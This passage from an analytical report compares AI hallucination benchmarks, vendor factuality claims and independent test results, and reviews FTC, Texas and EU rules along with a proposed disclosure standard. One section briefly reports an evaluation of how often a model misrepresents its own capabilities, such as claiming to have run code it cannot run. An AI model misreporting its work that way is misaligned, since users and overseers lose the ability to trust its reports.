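Jackson and colleagues give Claude Opus 5 a net score of 37 at "Max" effort and 35 at "Xhigh", the next level down. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra scored higher at the lower effort level, with 44 at "High" and 43 at "Xhigh". The benchmark asks each question only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

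The effort setting can also affect accuracy and caution differently. On v1.1, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Opus 5.5 at "Xhigh" among the three highest accuracies, but "Max" has the better net score. "Max" must therefore have given fewer wrong answers, by at least one per hundred questions. A user who wants the most correct answers might prefer a different setting from one who wants to avoid errors.

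Reasoning had a much larger effect on HalluHard's legal questions. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 was level with Claude Opus 4.5 or slightly behind, but at high effort it was about 19 points ahead. Reasoning may help more with checking whether a remembered citation is plausible than with recalling a single fact.

These differences matter because customers often run a cheaper setting than the one used for the headline result. On a separate test of office work, Artificial Analysis found that Opus 5 used about eight times as many output tokens at "Max" as at "Low". The published hallucination rate may not apply to a company that chooses low effort to save money.

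### Answers from a different model

Some of Claude Fable 5's published scores include answers from Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's classifiers checked each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry before it reached Fable. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 automatically answered flagged prompts. Outside developers who connected their own software received a refusal unless they chose to send the prompt to Opus 4.8.

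A tester can miss the switch to a fallback model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had replied. Leaderboard labels also may not identify the fallback model. The original AA-Omniscience board lists Opus 4.8 as Fable 5's fallback, but the v1.1 board labels Fable 5.1's setting only "Default Fallback".

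The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5's accuracy was 93.18%, the second-highest score, when Vals AI included the fallback answers. It fell to 55.56%, in 94th place, when Vals AI counted refusals as failures.

The lower score mainly measures how often the classifiers stepped in, and neither score measures Fable 5's knowledge of science. The 37.6-point difference comes from questions that Fable refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so Fable itself answered at most 62.4% of the questions. It got 55.56% of all the questions right, or at least 89% of those it answered.

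Vals AI's overall index fell by only 0.22 points, from 75.14% to 74.92%, because the refusals were concentrated in a few subjects. A law firm could reasonably ignore the difference, but a biology laboratory would be using a different model for much of its work.

Fallback can even make a hallucination rate look worse. Suppose Fable is scored on 1,000 questions with 650 correct answers, 220 wrong ones, and 130 partial answers or abstentions, for an Omniscience hallucination rate of 63%. The fallback model gave 80 of these responses, 45 of them correct and 15 wrong. If the tester counted those 80 as refusals, Fable's own answers would be unchanged, but the totals would become 605 correct answers, 205 wrong ones, and 190 partial answers or abstentions, and the rate would fall to 52%. The net score would also fall, from 43 to 40, because Fable would lose more correct answers than wrong ones.

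### Asking easy questions more than once

Repeating a question, as Full Fact did daily, helps separate occasional errors from constant ones. Suppose one model always fails on the same 3% of questions, while another has a 3% chance of failing on any question each time it is asked. Both will score about 97% on a single attempt. After four attempts, the first model will have answered 97% of the questions correctly every time, but the second only about 89% (0.97⁴).

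On November 24, 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark that repeats its questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 easy prompts, grouped into "families" of four closely related tasks. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

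The researchers tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. On a stricter score that requires consistent success across repeated attempts and related prompts, they averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, so the spread among them grew from two points to about 12. All five scored 100% when one success in several attempts was enough, so they could do the tasks, but not reliably.

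Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Rojas also writes that about one in thirteen easy questions still trips up the best model on repeated tries, but the 7.6% behind that statement is a share of question families, not of individual questions. The leading models got only 2% to 4% of individual answers wrong.

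With 136 families, Astra's 92.4% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so a narrow lead over second place could be due to chance. Prompt selection may also have affected the ranking. Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one of five older models failed on it at least once in four attempts. Two of those models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If newer models share their predecessors' weaknesses, this mix could have made the test slightly easier for OpenAI's newer models.

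The exam is also a poor substitute for a factuality test. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers, and a model that miscounts objects in an image may still be reliable about tax law. The exam's method would be easy to apply to factual questions, provided the tester reported the number of attempts. In the example above, the share of questions that the second model answers correctly on every attempt would fall from 89% with four attempts to 61% with sixteen, even though its error rate stays the same.

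### Comparing the effects

Vendors sometimes change a score without giving enough detail to identify the cause. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2% in its launch post, then changed it to 2% within about three hours. OpenAI also changed the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its "best estimate of available model performance". Astra's advantage over Sol shrank from 8.0 percentage points to 7.4, but its relative advantage grew from 66% to 79%.

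Several test conditions can also change between two scores. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate of 86% in April and GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% in November both come from AA-Omniscience, but the grader, question set and effort setting all changed between them. The newer model may well hallucinate less, but the 27-point difference doesn't measure by how much. A fair comparison would use scores for both models on v1.1 with the same grader.

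The table lists the size of each effect in the clearest available example. The rows use different tests and units, so a larger number doesn't always mean a more important cause.

| Cause | Example | Measured effect | Can it reverse a ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New grader | Claude Opus 5 on AA-Omniscience | Hallucination rate from 50% to about 61% | Possibly, if it affects models unequally |
| Two graders, same responses | FACTS Grounding check | 64% or 76% of responses pass | Possibly, if a grader favors one developer |
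| New articles and prompt | GPT-5 on Vectara's leaderboard | Hallucination rate from 1.4% to 15.1% | Yes, if models differ on easy and complex articles |
| Revised questions | Gemini 4 Argon on AA-Omniscience | Hallucination rate from 15.1% to 4.3% | Yes: Claude Fable 5.1 passed GPT-6 Astra on net score |
| Browsing | o3 on biographies | False claims from 24.2% to 5.7% | Yes: o4-mini passed o3 |
| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2 on HalluHard's legal questions | Hallucination rate from 46.4% to 25.7% | Yes: GPT-5.2 moved clearly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 |
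| Counting refusals as failures | Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond | Accuracy from 93.18% to 55.56% | Yes: second place to 94th |
| Requiring consistent answers | Top five models on Humanity's First Exam | From 96–98% to 80.5–92.4% | Possibly, since models with similar averages can differ in consistency |

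## Where developers' and independent figures agree and differ

Changing the grader or giving a model web search can change its score more than a new release does. A gap between a developer's figure and an outside tester's therefore doesn't show that either is wrong. The two figures contradict each other only if they measure the same kind of error by the same model, in the same setting, on the same kind of question.

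The direction of a change is easier to compare than its size. If a developer finds fewer errors in replies to its users, and an outside tester finds fewer wrong answers to expert questions, the results support each other even though the percentages differ. The table lists five claims, each with the closest outside measurement.

| Model or product | Developer's or vendor's figure | Independent figure | Direction | Same model and setting? |
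|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3% fewer responses with errors than GPT-5.4 | Wrong answers to 37% of AA-Omniscience questions, down from 49% for GPT-5 | Both improved | Same new model, but a different baseline and no search |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% on an internal benchmark, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Net score of 44, which led AA-Omniscience in early September 2026 | Both improved | Same model, but effort may differ |
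| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% of claims incorrect | 36% to 53% of claims failed in HalluHard's three citation fields | Levels far apart | Same model, with search in both, but different questions and definitions |
| Grok 4.1 | 4.22%, down from 12.09% for an earlier model | AA-Omniscience result for Grok 4.1 Fast | No valid comparison | Different variant |
| Lexis+ AI | "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" | Hallucinations in 17% of answers | Contradictory on the ordinary reading | Same product |

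Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate for Grok can neither confirm nor refute xAI's, because the two companies tested different variants in different ways. In November 2025, xAI reported that the rate had fallen to 4.22% on information-seeking queries that users had sent to Grok. Artificial Analysis tested Grok 4.1 Fast without web search.

### GPT-5.5 and the 86%

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 had improved on GPT-5.4, while an outside tester's 86% rate for GPT-5.5 drew attention because rival models had much lower rates. These findings can both be true, since a model can improve on its predecessor and still do worse than its competitors.

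The AA-Omniscience results show both agreement and differences. The shares of correct and wrong answers below are calculated from the published accuracy, net scores and hallucination rates, so they are approximate and some columns don't add up to exactly 100%. The share of given answers that were wrong leaves out partially correct answers.

| | GPT-5, November 2025 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 |
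|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 39% | 57% | 55% | 46% |
| Wrong | 49% | 37% | 22% | 20% |
| Partially correct or abstained | 12% | 6% | 22% | 35% |
| Omniscience hallucination rate | 81% | 86% | 50% | 36% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 56% | 39% | 29% | 30% |
| Net score | About −10 | 20 | 33 | 26 |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the hallucination rate rose by five points while the number of wrong answers fell by 12 per 100 questions. The rate rose because GPT-5.5 left fewer questions without a correct answer and guessed on nearly all of those. Artificial Analysis ran GPT-5.5 at a higher effort setting and replaced its grader in the first half of 2026, so the fall of 12 isn't exact. Still, accuracy rose by 18 points, much more than one would expect from those changes alone. The drop in wrong answers on this outside test supports OpenAI's claim that its models had improved.

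GPT-5.5 also did worse than both rivals on every measure of error in the table, though the size of the gap depends heavily on the denominator. The gap with Opus 4.7 is 50 points by hallucination rate, 17 points as a share of all questions, and nine points as a share of answers given. The nine-point gap matters most to a lawyer who has just received an answer from GPT-5.5. The 50-point gap mainly reflects how rarely GPT-5.5 declines to answer when it lacks the correct answer.

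### A defense of GPT-5.5

On the technology forum Hacker News, a commenter who wrote as an OpenAI employee responded to criticism of the 86% figure with several points. The reply was informal, the commenter described it as biased, and it doesn't commit OpenAI to anything. The points are still worth checking because a vendor would probably raise them about any closed-book test.

One was that AA-Omniscience gives models no web search, although OpenAI trains its models to use search in its products. This is true, so the 86% doesn't describe ChatGPT with search switched on. But Gemini and Claude had no search either, so its absence doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 guessed more often than they did.

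Search might not close the gap, either. On HalluHard, it helped Claude Opus 4.5 about twice as much as GPT-5.2 Thinking. A model has to recognize when it needs to look something up, and one that rarely answers "I don't know" may search less often than it should. Both models are older, but this could apply to newer ones too.

The commenter also objected that the test gives no credit for hedging, such as naming a likely answer while admitting doubt. The test does leave models little room to express doubt, which could greatly affect the results. To match Opus 4.7's 36% rate, GPT-5.5 would have needed to flag about 58% of its wrong answers as doubtful, and the grader would have had to treat those as abstentions. Whether GPT-5.5 could have flagged that many is unknown. Its rivals would also have benefited, because they would have flagged some of their own wrong answers.

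A tester could settle this by asking each model to state its confidence with every answer. If GPT-5.5 reported much lower confidence in its wrong answers than in its correct ones, the objection would be strong. If its reported confidence was the same for both, chat users would be no better off than the test suggests.

As the commenter pointed out, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, but per 100 questions it gave only about two more correct answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and about 15 more wrong ones. On these figures, GPT-5.5 is the better choice only for someone who thinks a wrong answer does at most about a tenth as much harm as a correct answer does good. GPT-5.5 compares better with Opus 4.7, giving 11 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice for someone who thinks a wrong answer does up to about two-thirds as much harm as a correct answer does good.

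Another argument was that people should verify anything important if a model is wrong more than 1% of the time, whether the rate is 30% or 70%. This argument has some merit. Suppose a researcher checks every answer and never misses an error. With GPT-5.5, the researcher would check about 94 answers per 100 questions, then research the 43 questions the model hadn't answered correctly. With Opus 4.7, the researcher would check only 65 answers but research 54 questions. If checking is quick and research is slow, GPT-5.5 saves more time.

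But many people, including some of the lawyers in Charlotin's database, don't check that carefully. An answer of "I don't know" is much safer than a confident guess for someone who checks only the answers that look suspicious.

The commenter also said that OpenAI's models improved substantially from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 on an internal test built from prompts that had previously led to hallucinations. OpenAI's published results support this for individual claims. For whole responses, the error rate fell 18% with GPT-5.4 and 3% with GPT-5.5. If both comparisons used the same prompts and grader, the combined reduction is about 20% (0.82 × 0.97 = 0.80). Testing on prompts that older models failed can also favor newer models.

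A model that asks clarifying questions may do better on AA-Omniscience even if it is just as likely to hallucinate after getting the clarification, because the instructions invite a model to say when it needs more context, and such a response contains no wrong answer. The effect is probably small, since Artificial Analysis revised or removed ambiguous questions. A tester could measure the effect by supplying the missing context and grading the next answer.

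None of these points shows that the 86% was wrong, and the commenter didn't say it was. The reply ended with praise for Anthropic's work and a hope that OpenAI would catch up on the test. The most likely reason for the apparent conflict is that OpenAI measured progress since GPT-5.4, while Artificial Analysis measured willingness to admit ignorance. The published figures are enough to establish that, but not how GPT-5.5 would have compared with Claude and Gemini if all three had been able to search.

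### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra

For GPT-6 Astra, both testers found an improvement, but OpenAI's number may not measure factual errors. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page, gives rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". The page lists this result with alignment tests, such as whether a model stays within its authorized scope. It also reports there that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities in one evaluation. The hallucination rates differ by a factor of 2.9, so the two results could easily come from the same test. If so, the 4.2% would cover statements such as "I've run the code" from a model that can't run code, and might not include a wrong date or drug dose.

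This is an inference, but OpenAI's results for a later model fit it. Blake (2026), in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls*, gives GPT-6.1 Terra a factual error rate of 16.7% at low reasoning effort in OpenAI's internal testing, down from 53.6%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* presents Terra as an improvement on GPT-5.6 Terra, so the 53.6% is presumably the older model's rate. The only hallucination test listed in the contents of OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations that users had flagged for errors, and both rates probably come from that test. Terra is a cheaper model than Astra, but a different test seems a better explanation for rates so far above 4.2%.

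Blake takes the 16.7% to mean that Terra still fails in about one of every six responses. That is too pessimistic for normal use if the prompts are flagged conversations, because OpenAI expects much higher error rates on those. But the fall from 53.6% to 16.7% is too large to be chance. By the formula used earlier, about 22 responses per model would be enough to detect it.

Prompt selection could explain part of Terra's improvement. In the earlier example, rerunning two equally accurate models on prompts flagged by one model's users made the other look 33% better. If selection favored Terra by that much, its real reduction would be about 53% instead of 69%. The low effort setting may also matter, because Astra's gains over Sol on flagged conversations were largest at very low effort. A company that runs Terra at high effort may not get a 69% reduction.

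Astra's 4.2% rate is uncertain. OpenAI changed it to 2% on launch day, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that by the evening of September 4 the rates were back to 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. A spokesperson said that most evaluations have noise within a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. Two points of noise is minor for a score of 60%, but it is about half of Astra's rate. If each rate could be off by two points in either direction, Astra's rate could be anywhere from 39% to 85% lower than Sol's.

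The number of test items would help readers judge that uncertainty. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card gives barely any details about the internal hallucination benchmark and omits even the number of items. With independent samples, about 90 items per model would be enough to make the difference between 4.2% and 12.2% statistically significant:

(1.96 / 0.08)² × (0.042 × 0.958 + 0.122 × 0.878) ≈ 88.

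The same calculation for a change from 4.2% to 2% gives about 475 items. If the benchmark has only a few hundred, two runs of the same model could differ by 2.2 percentage points by chance. Astra's advantage over Sol is therefore fairly secure, but its size is uncertain.

Artificial Analysis had also tested Sol, so Astra's lead on AA-Omniscience at "High" effort means it did at least as well as Sol. This supports OpenAI's general claim of better factuality, but a higher net score can come from more correct answers as well as fewer wrong ones, and the result doesn't confirm a two-thirds reduction in any measure.

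The settings may not match either. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort level, so the 4.2% and the 12.2% could come from different levels. OpenAI also notes that it ran its tests in a research environment or through its API, where results can differ slightly from those in ChatGPT.

Artificial Analysis's overall index would have been little help to a buyer checking a factuality claim. OpenAI gives scores of 61.2 for Astra and 60.9 for Sol on that index. The hallucination rate has little weight in the total, so a small decline in coding could cancel out a large improvement in that rate.

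### A better net score with a higher hallucination rate

Independent figures from a single test can also rank models differently. Artificial Analysis ran Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon on the same version of AA-Omniscience at the same effort level, so the comparison is unusually clean. Carbon had a higher hallucination rate than Argon (11% versus 4%) but also a higher net score (54 versus 46).

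Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, while Argon answered 48% correctly and 2% incorrectly. If Carbon had given all of Argon's answers plus some more, about four in five of the extra answers would have been correct. Argon is still the better choice for someone who considers a wrong answer more than about four times as bad as a correct answer is good.

If Google advertised Carbon as more reliable than Argon, a critic could cite the hallucination rate to call the claim false, and Google could cite the net score to defend it. Both scores come from the same answers to the same questions. They support different conclusions because Carbon attempts more questions and they treat the additional answers differently.

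### One model at 0.8% and at 53%

The largest gap in the first table is for GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI and HalluHard (Fan et al.) both gave the model web access and counted individual claims, but the error rates they reported differ by a factor of 45 to 66.

Much of the difference probably comes from how each test defines an error. OpenAI's grader checks for factual errors, so a true statement with a poor citation could pass its test but fail HalluHard.

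The definition may not explain the whole gap. Even the share of research claims with a false or incorrect reference, 6.4%, is eight times OpenAI's rate. Fan and colleagues designed difficult questions that depend on specialist sources, while OpenAI drew its prompts from ChatGPT traffic, which includes many easier subjects. Different graders could also contribute. Separating these causes would require checking whether each claim that failed HalluHard was actually false.

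Until then, neither figure disproves the other. OpenAI's test is closer to the conditions of a student using ChatGPT to settle an ordinary factual question, while HalluHard is much closer to those of a scientist asking for a literature review with citations. The 0.8% figure would badly mislead the scientist.

### Absolute claims are easier to contradict

Outsiders can't easily contradict a percentage reduction measured on private prompts because they can't repeat the comparison. LexisNexis's promise allowed no exceptions, so auditors could test it with any mix of questions. The 17% rate that Magesh and colleagues found contradicts the promise if LexisNexis meant that the cited case supports the answer, but not if it meant only that the links lead to real documents.

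A Thomson Reuters executive's statement that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero" is slightly harder to refute. The auditors found a 33% hallucination rate in Westlaw's tool, but they used deliberately difficult queries. If only one in ten of customers' queries were that hard, and the tool never hallucinated on the others, the overall rate would be 3.3%, which some people would call nearly zero. That assumption is optimistic, because the tools also made errors on questions that lawyers commonly research, but the auditors didn't measure the mix of queries in ordinary use. Their results do contradict the statement for difficult legal research.

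### Why these cases don't give a rate of exaggeration

One of the five claims in the first table conflicts with independent evidence. Five claims are too few to estimate how often vendors exaggerate. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such claims would run from under 1% to about 72%.

The published cases aren't a random sample. They attract attention because the numbers clash or the claim is unusually bold. Suppose vendors make 40 factuality claims in a year, and independent tests conflict with ten of them. If writers discuss all ten conflicts but only six of the 30 agreements, readers will see conflicts in 63% of the published cases, although the true share is 25%.

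OpenAI also accounts for three of the five cases, mainly because it publishes a factuality result with most of its releases. A company that publishes no figure can't appear in the table. Counting conflicts would therefore make the more open company look worse, and it would miss vendors that mention factuality only when the results are good.

The developers' and independent figures also lack a common unit, so subtracting one from the other can't show how much a vendor exaggerated. OpenAI's 3% is a relative reduction in flawed responses, while AA-Omniscience's 12-point fall is an absolute change in wrong answers. Calculating the exaggeration would require knowing the true improvement on the vendor's own prompts, which no outside test in the table measures.

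Some exaggeration also comes from writers who repeat a vendor's figure. WTF? w/ QuHarrison (2026) described GPT-5.5 Instant as more reliable than its predecessors, citing the 52.5% reduction. For that figure, OpenAI compared the model with one predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, on high-stakes topics such as medicine and law. Anyone counting misleading claims would have to decide whether to blame the developer, the writer who repeated the figure, or neither.

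## What would make a factuality claim verifiable

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, already requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it. Its policy statement on this requirement, known as substantiation, covers products and services in general, so it applies to chatbots too (FTC, 1984).

An advertiser that cites a test must have at least the evidence it advertises. A claim of 52.5% fewer hallucinations implies a test, so OpenAI would need results that produce that figure. When an advertisement doesn't imply a particular kind of evidence, the FTC weighs several factors, including the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing, and how much evidence experts consider reasonable. A claim about medical answers should therefore need more support than one about film trivia.

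The rule also covers what an advertisement reasonably implies. Someone who reads that a chatbot hallucinates less on medical prompts could reasonably expect fewer errors in answers to their own medical questions. A developer that tested only unusually difficult prompts might not have evidence to support that expectation.

However, substantiation doesn't have to be public. The FTC requests it privately from individual companies and expects to reveal an investigation only rarely before it ends. A company can therefore comply fully without giving its customers any way to check the figure.

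In 2025, the FTC acted against two companies over the accuracy of AI products. In February, it finalized an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer." The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the product's output matched a human lawyer's. In April, the FTC announced a proposed order against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. In independent testing, the detector was 53% accurate on general-purpose text, and the FTC alleged that Workado had trained or adapted it only for academic writing. A vendor that measures a hallucination rate on one kind of prompt and advertises the result for all kinds would run a similar risk, although neither case concerned hallucination rates.

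### The Pieces settlement

The closest case to a dispute over a hallucination rate came from Texas. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that summarizes patients' conditions and drafts clinical notes. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised fewer than one "severe" hallucination per 100,000 and a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001%, which is the same limit expressed as a percentage.

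The Texas Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* (2024) that a state investigation had found these metrics "likely inaccurate". They may have deceived hospitals, at least four of which were sending Pieces patient data in real time. The announcement doesn't include an error rate measured by the state, so it gives readers no better figure.

Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its rate. In a statement quoted in The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, it objected that the state had brought up product safety, which the agreement doesn't mention. It also pointed out that the industry has no common system for classifying the risk of hallucinations in hospital summaries.

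A rate that low is very hard to establish. If a tester checks *n* summaries and finds no severe hallucinations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 summaries without a severe hallucination. At five minutes each, checking them would take one person 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, so it had enough to test, and software could have done much of the checking, but the result would depend on how many severe hallucinations the software missed.

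A factuality claim also needs a stated unit to be verifiable. One severe hallucination per 100,000 statements would mean about one per 5,000 summaries if each summary contained 20 statements. The rates the attorney general quoted don't include the unit Pieces used.

Texas and Pieces settled through an assurance of voluntary compliance, a formal promise that the state filed in court. *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (Rangel, 2024) dates the filing to late August 2024. Pieces paid no civil penalty, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation. The obligations last five years, but Pieces said the attorney general could end them after one year.

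Lawyers' accounts of the settlement's main requirement differ. Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG’s Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024) says Pieces must disclose what any advertised metric means and how the company calculated it. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) says Pieces must advertise only figures that an independent auditor's findings support. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* presents these as alternatives, which would reconcile the other two accounts.

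Pieces also agreed not to misrepresent its accuracy, testing or training data, and to disclose any financial arrangements with people who endorse its products. It must give customers documents that explain the data or models used in training, the product's intended purpose, its known risks, and the misuses that make errors more likely. The documents must also contain the information users reasonably need in order to watch for patterns of inaccuracy. If the state asks in writing about compliance, Pieces has 30 days to answer.

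These terms would help a hospital understand a claim, but they might not let it check one. The accounts don't mention any duty to publish the number of summaries examined, the grader's error rate or sample outputs. The settlement also binds only Pieces, and no court decided whether the advertised rate was false.

### Europe's accuracy rule

The European Union's AI Act is more specific. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate enough for their purpose and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must declare in the instructions for use the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The article doesn't set a minimum score or prescribe a metric, so a provider could declare either a claim-level or a response-level error rate.

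High-risk systems include those used to screen job applicants, assess people's credit or mark exams, as well as AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. They also include tools intended to help judges research and interpret the law. A legal research assistant could therefore fall under Article 15 when its vendor sells it to courts, but not when the vendor sells it to law firms.

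The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postpones Article 15 without changing its wording. The article now applies to the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

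A general chatbot isn't high-risk just because people ask it about their health or legal rights. If another company turns it into a hiring tool, that company becomes the provider, and the chatbot's developer must tell it about known limitations and give it access for testing. The developer can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers must document evaluation results and give them to regulators on request, but they don't have to publish a hallucination rate.

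### NIST's draft guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted more detailed advice on testing, AI 800-2, which covers how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyze and report the results (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, 2026). *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) describes the draft's main recommendations. Testers should define what they want to measure and how they will use the result, and document whether the benchmark is a direct measure or a proxy. They should also make conditions comparable across models, report confidence intervals or standard errors, and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark tested.

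The draft treats internet access as an especially important choice because a model with access can look up the answers to a test. This complicates factuality tests, because a chatbot with search should look up answers. A tester can allow search but block pages that contain the test questions, and record every page the model opens.

Such guidance may still not cover some of the most important parts of a vendor's claim. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, published best practices in July that don't cover how testers should build their own evaluations or interpret the results. OpenAI's 52.5% figure depends heavily on both. In a comment on NIST's draft, researchers at Princeton argued that reliability should be a main objective of testing alongside accuracy.

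AI 800-2 is voluntary. NIST released the draft on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31, but its list of announcements still showed no final version in early December. For now, a company that promotes a general chatbot in the United States has to follow the substantiation rule and similar state laws, but none of these measures requires it to let the public check its hallucination figures.

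### A minimum disclosure

A developer could make its claims much easier to check without waiting for new laws. It would need to publish:

- the exact version of the model, its reasoning effort, its tools and any fallback model
- how the developer chose the prompts, how many it used, and whether it kept them out of training
- the exact version of the comparison model, rerun on the same prompts under the same conditions
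- the definition of an error, including how it treats minor mistakes and claims that nobody can verify
- the grader, and how its verdicts compared with those of human experts
- the number of correct, wrong and declined answers from each model
- a confidence interval for the difference between the models
- a random sample of outputs with the grader's verdicts.

"The same conditions" has to include the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it remembers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, with an OpenAI harness. News reports, including TNW's own, compared this with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the benchmark's standard harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement over Sol, but more than a third of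 the apparent gain came from the difference in harnesses.

Long replies need slightly different counts, because a model can answer half of a question and decline the rest. A developer could count how many claims were true, false or impossible to verify, how many responses contained at least one false claim, and how many avoided the main question. The last count is needed because a model can cut its error rate by giving vague answers.

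The confidence interval should account for differences between prompts. In AI 800-3, NIST recommends a family of statistical models for this and demonstrates them with results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. These statistical models can allow for some questions being harder than others, instead of assuming that every answer is an independent draw. The same approach would suit claims grouped within responses.

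Sample outputs let readers judge how serious the errors are, which error totals don't show. A lawyer who reads 50 replies can see whether the counted errors are misspelled case names or invented rulings. The replies need to be chosen at random, because examples picked by the marketing department wouldn't be representative.

### The 52.5% claim, rewritten

OpenAI has disclosed some of this information about GPT-5.5 Instant in its announcement and system card, but not enough for anyone to repeat the test.

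| Item | What OpenAI disclosed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model and setting | GPT-5.5 Instant, announced May 5, 2026 | Whether the model could search; whether the figure also applies to the June version |
| Prompts | Difficult questions on subjects such as medicine, law and finance | Number of prompts; how OpenAI judged difficulty; whether the prompts stayed out of training |
| Comparison model | GPT-5.3 Instant, probably rerun in its latest version | Exact version; confirmation that tools and settings matched |
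| Error | A factual error in a claim | Treatment of minor errors and unverifiable claims |
| Grader | A model with web access | Share of false claims caught; share of true claims rejected |
| Counts | 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims | Numbers of true and false claims and declined answers |
| Uncertainty | Gains described as "significant" | Confidence interval; name of any statistical test |
| Sample outputs | An algebra conversation in the announcement | Random, graded replies from the high-stakes prompts |

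A complete version would still fit in a paragraph. In this example, all the details that OpenAI hasn't published are invented:

> We tested GPT-5.5 Instant (May 5 version) and GPT-5.3 Instant (latest version), both with search, on 2,000 difficult medical, legal and financial prompts that we had kept out of training. GPT-5.5 Instant made 380 false claims out of 20,000 (1.9%), and GPT-5.3 Instant made 800 out of 20,000 (4.0%). This is a 52.5% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 60%. GPT-5.5 Instant declined 60 prompts, and GPT-5.3 Instant declined 45. Judged against human experts' labels, our grader caught 85% of false claims and wrongly rejected 1% of true ones. We have published the grader's instructions and 200 random replies.

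The interval assumes that clustering doubles the variance. Treating every claim as independent would give a narrower range, from 46% to 58%.

The estimated improvement depends on the grader's false alarm rate. If the grader rejects 1% of true claims, about 198 of the new model's 380 recorded errors are true statements. At that rate, correcting both models' results for false alarms and missed errors leaves about 214 false claims for the new model and 714 for the old one, a reduction of 70%. With a false alarm rate of 0.5%, the reduction would be 60%. Better disclosure could therefore strengthen a developer's claim, though it could also expose problems with it.

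Experts could make most of this correction with less work than measuring the false alarm rate precisely would take, by reviewing all 1,180 claims that the grader marked as false across the two models. At ten minutes per claim, this would take about 200 hours. Errors the grader missed would still make both models look better than they are, but they would distort the percentage reduction only if the grader missed a larger share for one model than for the other.

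### Four ways to check the claim

Even a complete disclosure requires readers to trust the developer. Outsiders could check it by using published test data or private questions held by a third party, by sending an auditor into the company, or by testing the product repeatedly after release.

| | Public data | Third party's private questions | Auditor inside the company | Repeated tests after release |
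|---|---|---|---|---|
| User privacy | Poor if the prompts are real conversations | Good if the tester writes the questions | Fairly good, with strict confidentiality | Good if the tester writes the questions |
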